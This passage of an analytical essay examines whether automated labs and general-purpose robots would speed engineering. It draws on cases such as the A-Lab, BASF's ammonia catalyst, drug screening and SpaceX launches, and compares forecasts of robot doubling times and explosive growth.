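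Other groups have done both better and worse. One made 15 of its 16 targets, none of them previously reported, after restricting its search to a well-understood family of compounds. Another tried to make 15 sulphides and selenides and made none. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the first group may have succeeded because of the family it chose. Having more robots repeat the same attempts could not make as large a difference to the success rate.

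The A-Lab has since worked more systematically, reacting pairs of ingredients to build a dataset of which ones combine (*The Precursor Genome*, 2026). *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) uses data from such reactions to predict the temperature at which a reaction begins. Thousands of routine results like these could help AI choose better targets. But so far, automated synthesis has "not considerably changed the overall rate" of discovering and making materials, according to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026).

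### Waiting for the furnace

Ceder's group also built a version of the A-Lab inside a sealed box of nitrogen, for materials that air would spoil. Between 3 November and 26 December 2025, this version made and tested 352 samples of a lithium compound that might replace the liquid in batteries. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory for Air-Sensitive Lithium Halide Spinel* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that people designed 89 of the samples and AI agents based on GPT-5 designed the other 263.

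Their paper is unusually useful because it gives the time for each step.

| Step | Average time |
|---|---|
| Measuring out powders | 19 minutes |
| Mixing | 20 minutes |
| Heating | 21 hours |
| Grinding and preparing for X-rays | 37 minutes |

The robots' handling takes 76 minutes of a process that lasts more than 22 hours, so even infinitely fast robots would finish each sample only about 6% sooner. Throughput is much easier to raise. The laboratory's two furnaces hold six samples each, so it can heat 12 at once if those in the same furnace need the same temperatures. Over 53 days, the furnaces could have handled more than 700 samples. They handled about half that, so something besides the furnaces was also slowing the work.

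The missing time may include the steps people still did. People sealed each sample under a plastic film and carried it to an X-ray machine outside the box, and the measurement of how well lithium moved through the material was only partly automated. Fei and colleagues say they could have automated everything but left some of the handling to people for reasons of cost, reliability and flexibility. A general-purpose robot might take over these kinds of jobs.

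The agents were looking for samples that conducted well and had the right crystal structure. One of their first 75 samples met both conditions, as did four of their last 75. Even if the agents had learned nothing, there would have been a nearly one in five chance that at least four of the five successes fell in the last 75.

An agent showed stronger evidence of learning with a compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine that had done poorly in the first tests. It noticed signs that the ingredients had not fully reacted and raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C. A closely related mixture then conducted about three times as well, an improvement that more tests at the original temperature would not have found.

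In another promising material, the agents could not remove an impurity without losing the good conductivity, which suggested that the impurity was responsible for it. They also repeatedly attributed differences between samples to the arrangement of the metal atoms, but the laboratory had no instrument to check this. A better instrument might have resolved several of these questions at once, while testing more samples would have raised more of them.

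CRESt, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a clearer success. It explored more than 900 combinations of ingredients for a fuel-cell catalyst and ran 3,500 electrical tests, according to MIT News. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight metals, gave record power for a cell that runs on formate salt. According to a JoVE summary, the work took three months and improved performance per dollar 9.3-fold. Catalysts suit this approach well because a short electrical test measures almost exactly what the designers care about, though finding out how long a catalyst will last takes slower tests.

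### Thousands of catalysts at BASF

Mass testing has worked without AI. In 1909, the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser, at high pressure over an osmium catalyst. But osmium was far too rare for industry, and his other good catalyst, uranium, stopped working when exposed to traces of oxygen or water.

The chemical company BASF assigned Alwin Mittasch to find a replacement catalyst. His team built small test reactors that needed little catalyst and were quick to reload, and ran many of them side by side. By early 1912 they had carried out about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials.

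A surprising result guided the search. Late in 1909, a sample of Swedish iron ore worked well, although pure iron did not. Mittasch concluded that something else in the ore was helping, so his team added other substances to iron, first singly and then in combination. Iron with small amounts of aluminium oxide and potassium proved cheap, active and durable. Factories still use very similar catalysts.

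This is nearly the best case for premise 6. No theory of the time could predict which additives would help, the amount of ammonia produced gave a clear test result, and the result in a small reactor held up in a large one. More test reactors would probably have found the recipe sooner. But the decisive clue came within the first year, and the team could not have chosen its later tests without it.

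The catalyst also solved only part of the problem. The first larger steel reactors burst after a few days because hot hydrogen seeped into the metal and removed the carbon that made it strong. Carl Bosch, who led the project, eventually lined the reactors with soft iron and drilled small holes in the outer steel to let the hydrogen escape. BASF opened its first ammonia factory in 1913, about three years after finding the main ingredients of the catalyst. Running a hundred times as many catalyst tests would have done little to shorten those three years.

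### More molecules, but not more drugs

Drug companies made a much larger investment in mass testing in the 1990s. Combinatorial chemistry builds molecules from interchangeable parts. With 100 choices for each of three positions, a laboratory can make a million molecules from 300 building blocks. Robots then test them against a protein involved in a disease. Jack Scannell and colleagues estimated in 2012 that such methods had multiplied the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 during the 1980s and 1990s.

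Mass testing enormously increased throughput at one stage of drug research, but the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, kept halving about every nine years, as it had since 1950. Many things pushed costs up over that period, including stricter safety rules and the need to beat good existing drugs, so mass testing may still have helped, but not enough to offset them.

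Between 1995 and 2001, the company that is now GlaxoSmithKline ran 70 large screening campaigns for new antibiotics, using a collection that held between about 260,000 and 530,000 compounds. The campaigns produced only five compounds good enough to develop further. Most of the campaigns tested only whether a compound could block a particular bacterial protein. Many molecules can do that in a dish, but few can get into a living bacterium and stay there, and a collection built up for other diseases contained few with the right properties.

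When a drug screen does succeed, the slow part is testing the drug in patients. The cancer drug sorafenib began with a screen of about 200,000 compounds in the mid-1990s, and combinatorial chemistry helped improve the first hit. Doctors started testing the drug in patients in 2000, and American regulators approved it in December 2005. Even if the laboratory work had taken no time, the trials would still have lasted more than five years.

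### Four flights to reach orbit

Rockets are at the other extreme, with few trials and a lot to learn from each. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, reached orbit on its fourth attempt.

| Flight | Date | Time since the previous flight | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2006 | – | A corroded nut let fuel leak, and the engine caught fire |
| 2 | March 2007 | 12 months | Fuel sloshing in the second stage made it lose control |
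| 3 | August 2008 | 16 months | The first stage bumped into the second after they separated |
| 4 | September 2008 | 8 weeks | The rocket reached orbit |

Each failure came later in the flight than the one before or involved something that earlier flights could not have shown. If SpaceX had launched ten rockets in the first round, some of the nuts might have held, and the engineers might have learned about the sloshing a year earlier. They would not have learned about the collision, because it came from an engine that first flew on the third rocket. This engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down. Ground tests had missed the push because air pressure hid it, but in the near-vacuum at high altitude it was enough to drive one stage into the other.

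The time between flights depended mostly on what the engineers had to change. During the long gap before the third flight, they switched to the new engine. The last gap was short because the next rocket was nearly ready and the engineers only had to make it wait a few seconds longer before separating its stages.

SpaceX's much larger Starship comes closer to mass production. The company built several prototypes that it never flew because newer designs had made them obsolete, so a shortage of rockets was not the main limit on testing. Starship's first 11 full test flights, from April 2023 to October 2025, were 13 weeks apart on average, with gaps ranging from five to 30 weeks.

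The longest gap between flights followed the first one, when the engines tore up the concrete under the launch pad. SpaceX had to rebuild the pad, and American regulators listed 63 corrective actions for the company. Before the fifth flight, SpaceX said that the rocket was ready and waiting for a licence. Early in 2025, the upper stages of two successive Starships failed at about the same point in the flight. SpaceX had repaired the first fault, which let the second rocket fly long enough for a different fault to appear.

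### What general-purpose robots would add

The scarce part of the work differed between cases. The next table lists their figures, with a dash where there is no clear count of rounds.

| Case | Trials | Rounds | Time | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 29,527 mixtures | 6 | 6 months | Protein 40% cheaper | Work between rounds; measurement |
| A-Lab, 2023 | About 357 experiments | – | 17 days | 36 of 57 targets made, novelty disputed | Measurement; choice of targets |
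| Air-free A-Lab | 352 samples | More than 8 | 53 days | Successes rose from 1 to 4 in 75 | Heating time; measurement |
| CRESt | 3,500 tests | – | 3 months | Record power for one type of fuel cell | – |
| BASF catalyst | About 6,500 tests | – | About 3 years | A catalyst still in use | Number of trials, then reactor steel |
| Antibiotic screens | 70 screens of up to 530,000 compounds | – | 7 years | 5 compounds to develop | Choice of question |
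| Falcon 1 | 4 flights | 4 | 2.5 years | Reached orbit | Cycle time |

None of the modern laboratories relies on anything like a humanoid robot. In the A-Lab, an arm moves between precisely programmed positions, and a purpose-built machine weighs the powder. Ginkgo's machines can dispense hundreds of tiny drops faster and more accurately than any pair of hands. A million humanoids would be a poor substitute for this equipment. They would be more useful for building thousands of copies of it and for doing the jobs it doesn't do, such as sealing samples, replacing a blocked tube or preparing a new batch of bacterial extract.

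Those jobs may matter more than their share of the labour suggests, because they hold up the whole project. If robots and AI had cut the gap between the protein project's rounds to two days, six rounds would have taken 15 days instead of six months, which is about 12 times faster with the same number of trials. This assumes that the laboratory could run all of a round's plates at once, and that two days is enough time to grow bacteria, make DNA and obtain any new chemicals. The air-free A-Lab would gain far less on each sample, because the furnace step already takes nearly the whole day.

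Copying laboratories would greatly speed up searches that can be split into many separate experiments. The big databases each list around 100,000 compounds predicted to be stable. At 21 experiments a day, a single A-Lab would need 13 years to try each compound in one database once, and a thousand A-Labs would need five days. But they would produce 100,000 X-ray patterns, many of them ambiguous in the way that caused the dispute. Superintelligent AI should read such patterns much better than the software of 2023 did. Where a pattern doesn't contain enough information to show what was made, someone would have to make a different measurement. A confirmed new compound would still need much more development before it could be used in a working battery.

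Nobody has directly tested how a thousandfold increase in robots would affect these projects. The published cases are also skewed towards success, because laboratories rarely write up campaigns that found nothing and most recent campaigns involved quick, cheap measurements. Drug screening is the closest in scale to what the forecasts describe and has the most discouraging results, but its robots could do only one narrow task. Robots that could also make compounds, look after cell cultures and run animal studies would remove several of the later delays, though not the years of trials in patients.

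Hardware programmes might benefit more from general-purpose robots than from extra prototypes. After the first Starship flight, robot crews might have rebuilt the launch pad in weeks. But the system meant to destroy the rocket in an emergency had also taken far too long to work, so SpaceX had to redesign and retest it, and regulators had to accept the fix before the next launch.

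## How fast engineering would advance: the forecasts compared

Forecasts of very fast technological progress assume robots that, unlike the A-Lab's robotic arm, can build laboratories, factories and more robots, so that the number of experiments grows faster and faster. Forecasters usually express this as a robot doubling time, which is how long the number of robots takes to double when robots help build more of them. But twice as many robots might only make twice as many pumps of the same design. To convert a doubling time into a rate of engineering progress, forecasters also have to assume how much technology improves as the robots multiply.

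### Two ways to estimate a doubling time

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made the most detailed estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in May 2025 as a rough research note. They assume that robots and factories are no better than today's, but that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One of their estimates assumes that all machinery is used to make more machinery. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value. If they had made nothing but more buildings and equipment, they would have doubled their stock in about two years. The calculation leaves out labour, which makes up roughly half the cost of such goods, but running factories day and night should more than make up for that. Better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four,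 to a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because its owner may expect to use it for ten years. If the number of factories has to double in one year, that charge rises about tenfold. Builders would also have to work much faster than usual, at much higher cost. These problems raise the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing expensive engineers and managers with AI brings it back to about a year.

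Forethought gives less weight to this second calculation, which values the robots' work at current American wages. Those wages would probably fall if millions of robots did the same jobs. The result also depends on how well the robots work. If repairs, slow movement and ruined work cut their output to 30%, the five months would become nearly 17, not counting the extra cost of factories.

The note's main text puts the doubling time at around a year, while its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". Both calculations depend mainly on apparatus, since they estimate how quickly existing factories could produce more factories and robots of the same kind. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years.

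Forethought also expects a large gain before robots take over physical work. The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the best companies about three times as much. If AI brought everyone up to these levels, and many office workers moved to manual jobs, physical output might rise about tenfold. Laboratories could benefit early, because former office workers guided by AI through an earpiece could prepare samples before robots have the dexterity to do it.

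### How learning shortens the doubling time

The doubling time would stay at about a year if robots never became easier to make, but manufacturers usually improve with experience. A learning curve is the observed fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles. Forethought collected learning-curve figures from several industries.

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
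|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Mostly electrical goods | 2 to 5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before robots become twice as easy to make, at which point the number grows twice as fast. The only figure specific to robots, one doubling, comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which did not publish its data. The next table applies Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion to 12 million robots and an initial doubling time of a year.

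| Robots at the end of the doubling | Length if growth speeds up twofold with every doubling | Length if it takes three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 24 million | 12 months | 12 months |
| 48 million | 6 months | 9.5 months |
| 96 million | 3 months | 7.6 months |
| 192 million | 6 to 7 weeks | 6 months |
| 384 million | About 3 weeks | 4.8 months |
| 768 million | 11 days | 3.8 months |
| Total time | Just under 2 years | About 3 years 8 months |

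The middle column matches the boldest version of premise 6, in which progress rises in proportion to the number of experiments, so eight times as many robots make robots eight times easier to build. In the right-hand column, eight times as many robots make them only twice as easy to build. If continued, the middle column reaches an infinite number of robots within two years and the right-hand column within five, so something has to stop the process before then.

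### What a learning curve leaves out

Learning curves don't show how much of a fall in costs comes from experiments. A maker of robot joints may cut its costs because workers make fewer mistakes, suppliers offer bulk discounts or engineers test a better gear. If its laboratory ran a hundred times as many tests while the factory made the same number of joints, the learning curve could not predict the new cost. Falling prices also attract customers, so some of the growth in production happens because goods get cheaper, rather than the other way around.

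Learning curves also relate improvement to the number of units built, regardless of how long it takes to build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of installed capacity. But capacity took nearly 50 years to grow 100,000-fold, so each doubling took about three years on average, which gave engineers time to leave panels outside and see which ones failed.

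If the number of robots doubled every three weeks, it would double more than eight times during a six-month ageing test. By the end, over 99% of the robots in service would have been built after the test began. If the test revealed a design fault, nearly all the robots in service might have it.

Extending the curves far enough gives impossible results. Forethought estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids that used energy as efficiently as people, a billion times as many as factories have built so far. On the fastest learning curve, their number would by then double in less than a second. Forethought therefore uses animals as a guide to the shortest possible doubling time, which is days for fruit flies and about six weeks for rats. Its forecast of very fast growth depends on constant returns to research and cycle times that keep shrinking along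 with the cost of a robot.

### Whether superintelligence would learn faster

A reader of the note objected that superintelligent AI should need fewer doublings than people do, because it would learn more from each experiment. Davidson replied that this would probably bring a one-time gain. If superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot it built, the industry would improve as if it had built ten times as many, and might reach one-month doubling times with 10 billion robots instead of 100 billion. After that, each halving of the cost would take as many doublings as before.

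The reader answered with the example of a rope bridge. Modern engineers understand the physics and can measure their materials, so they can build a bridge that carries the required weight on the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. On this view, better thinking helps more on harder problems, and people may stop improving at a point where superintelligence would continue. Davidson found this plausible but thought the result might still be a single, much larger gain.

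Whether superintelligence gives a one-time gain in learning or a lasting increase in its rate makes little difference to the date. If the number of robots must double three times to halve the cost, the doubling time falls from a year to about three weeks in four and a half years. A one-time tenfold gain in learning at the start cuts this to just under two years. If superintelligence instead halves the cost with every doubling from the start, the fall also takes just under two years. The number of robots differs more, growing about 400-fold with the one-time gain and 16-fold with the faster rate.

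Both results may be too fast, because the initial one-year doubling time already includes some benefit from better management by AI. They also assume that superintelligence gets its extra knowledge immediately, which slow ageing tests would prevent.

### Growing like grass

*AI 2027* estimates that the special economic zones' economy would double in about a year if they had to supply everything themselves, which is almost the same as Forethought's figure. Trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster still. In the scenario, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, over a few years. That would shorten the world economy's current doubling time of about 20 years to about eight months.

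The scenario bases its one-year doubling time on the fact that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. This is a loose comparison, because the factory buys steel, electronics and machine tools from suppliers who would also have to expand. For faster growth, the scenario cites plants and insects, some of which double in weeks. It also describes a robot economy that spreads like algae, doubling twice a day until it covers the oceans. Living things show that physics allows such growth, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to produce grass.

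Kokotajlo defended the faster end of this range when discussing another scenario, *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*. He expected a robot economy with growth comparable to that of grass within a year or two, but stressed that he was not confident. As he read the other scenario, doubling times would stay near one year for decades. Its author had explained that AI research in the story continues at unprecedented speed, but AI systems still sometimes need expensive experiments, and a lack of intelligence holds up hardly anything.

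On Forethought's curves, Kokotajlo's estimate holds only if returns to research are near the favourable end. Growth reaches a three-week doubling time in just under two years if robots become twice as easy to make with every doubling, but in about seven years if that takes five doublings. The slower scenario requires almost no learning, or learning offset by something else, such as mines and power stations becoming harder to build. Even so, yearly doublings would multiply the number of robots about a millionfold in 20 years.

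Kokotajlo's estimate also depends on building factories much faster. Even at five times today's speed, a Chinese factory would take five to eight weeks to build. For the number of factories to double every three weeks, each one would have to equip several new ones at once, or builders would need a completely different kind of factory.

### Bombers and delivery robots

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander compares the scenario with Willow Run, an aircraft factory in Michigan. Three years after the American government asked Ford to build it, the factory was finishing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support and experience running large factories. Alexander admits that his doubts that a similar change could happen in one year are based only on "vague heuristics".

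Willow Run is good evidence that a determined country can expand its apparatus quickly, but weaker evidence about invention, because another company had already designed the bomber. Alexander also uses growth rates of 25% and 50% a year to illustrate half-hearted and full automation. An economy would double in about 3.1 years at the first rate and 1.7 years at the second, so even at the higher rate, it would grow more slowly than the zones in *AI 2027*.

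Cotra and Lee discuss a more demanding milestone, AI that could maintain and expand its own mines, power stations and chip factories if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening.

Lee accepts that learning curves become predictable once mass production has started, but he has doubts about getting apparatus to work well enough to justify mass production. Six years ago, he visited a company whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because of repairs and low profits.

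He also expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person on site for the rest. If a fixed number of people had to do 1% of the work, output could grow to at most 100 times what they would produce by doing all of it themselves, which is fewer than seven doublings. If they had to do 5%, the limit would be 20 times.

Lee also argues from tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become good enough to start an unfamiliar job badly and improve by trial and error. How long that improvement takes would depend on serial depth, because a mistake early in making a chip may not show until the chip is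 finished, weeks or months later, and may hide other mistakes.

### A century of progress in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts technological progress directly, arguing that AI will probably bring about a century of it in ten years. In the paper's growth formula, with λ at 0.75, making progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times as many researchers. That number must then grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace as new ideas get harder to find, so the total increase in research effort over the decade is about 600-fold. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

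These figures treat research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories, the paper also considers a version in which effective research is:

*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

Here *C* is the amount of thinking and *P* is the amount of physical labour and equipment. If *P* stays the same, progress ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much thinking, instead of 21.5 times. The paper allows for a further factor of ten over the decade, which is still tiny compared with ten million.

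However, this formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of test rigs. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, and the same 70% share for thinking, even infinite thinking would multiply effective research by only about 1.7 if *P* stayed the same, and progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

Robots matter much more in this version because they can raise *P*. With unlimited thinking, progress would be ten times as fast once physical labour and equipment had grown about 13-fold. If both doubled every year along with the robots, this would take a little under four years, or longer if equipment grew more slowly.

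Serial depth, meaning how many steps must be done one after another, could change the result even more. In a footnote crediting Trammell with the idea, the paper replaces the fixed λ with a logarithm, so that extra researchers help less and less once the most divisible tasks are taken. Ten million times as many researchers then make progress only about 13 times as fast, compared with an immediate increase of nearly 180,000-fold if λ is fixed at 0.75. According to the paper, a century of progress in a decade is no longer a clear conclusion under the logarithm, especially once ideas also become harder to find.

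*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies mainly that a century of progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enormously even if medicine and particle physics did not advance at all. AI could also reuse old data and put the equivalent of millions of years of thought into designing the best experiments. This makes the forecast more plausible but less informative about physical engineering, because it could come true even if pump seals, for example, improved only slightly faster than today.

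### Feedback between industries

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, several fields of research help one another. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

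The values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imply strong diminishing returns. After each doubling of technology, the next doubling takes about nine times as many researchers to achieve in the same time. An economy that doubled its output and hired twice as many scientists would fall far behind that pace, though it might not if it could also fill its laboratories with cheap AI copies and robots.

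In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. But they based the simulation on trends in AI progress, so it is a better guide to software than to engines. Automating tasks also doesn't shorten a wait such as the seal's 12-day run.

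Physical feedback loops may be slower than software ones but more likely to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that AI progress could keep accelerating at about 50% for better software alone, 65% for improvements in chip technology, and 80% for making more chips. Twice as many factories can make twice as many robots and chips, and if the extra AI finds any improvement at all, output more than doubles. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill similarly argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. They discuss weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources would impose.

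*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that a need for people, computing power or data can break a feedback loop, though a richer economy can pay for more computers and data collection. Much of the data engineers lack is test results, and spending more gets those sooner only if the trials can run in parallel.

The forecasts measure different things, so their figures are not direct rivals. The table shows which premise each one depends on most.

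| Forecast | Expected pace | Main premise |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Robots double in about a year, later in days or weeks | Apparatus at first, then returns to research |
| *AI 2027* | The zones' economy doubles in less than a year | Apparatus |
| Kokotajlo | Growth like grass within a year or two | Short cycle times |
| *A History of the Future*, as Kokotajlo reads it | Doubling times near a year for decades | Long cycle times and costly apparatus |
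| Alexander | Doubts a one-year industrial build-up | Apparatus |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI, more likely than not within 10 years | Returns to research |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI in about 50 years | Apparatus |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of progress in ten years | Returns to research and low serial depth |
| Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years in one simulation | Returns to research |

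Some of the disagreement about apparatus could narrow soon. Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids factories make and how quickly the robots improve. Lee would pay special attention to cost and ease of repair. He thinks cheap, reliable robots could do most jobs even with poor hands, if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Cotra also wants someone to map every step of AI production, from mines to chip factories, and count how many people each step still needs. A similar count for laboratories would show which experiments are delayed by the need for a technician and which by the test itself.
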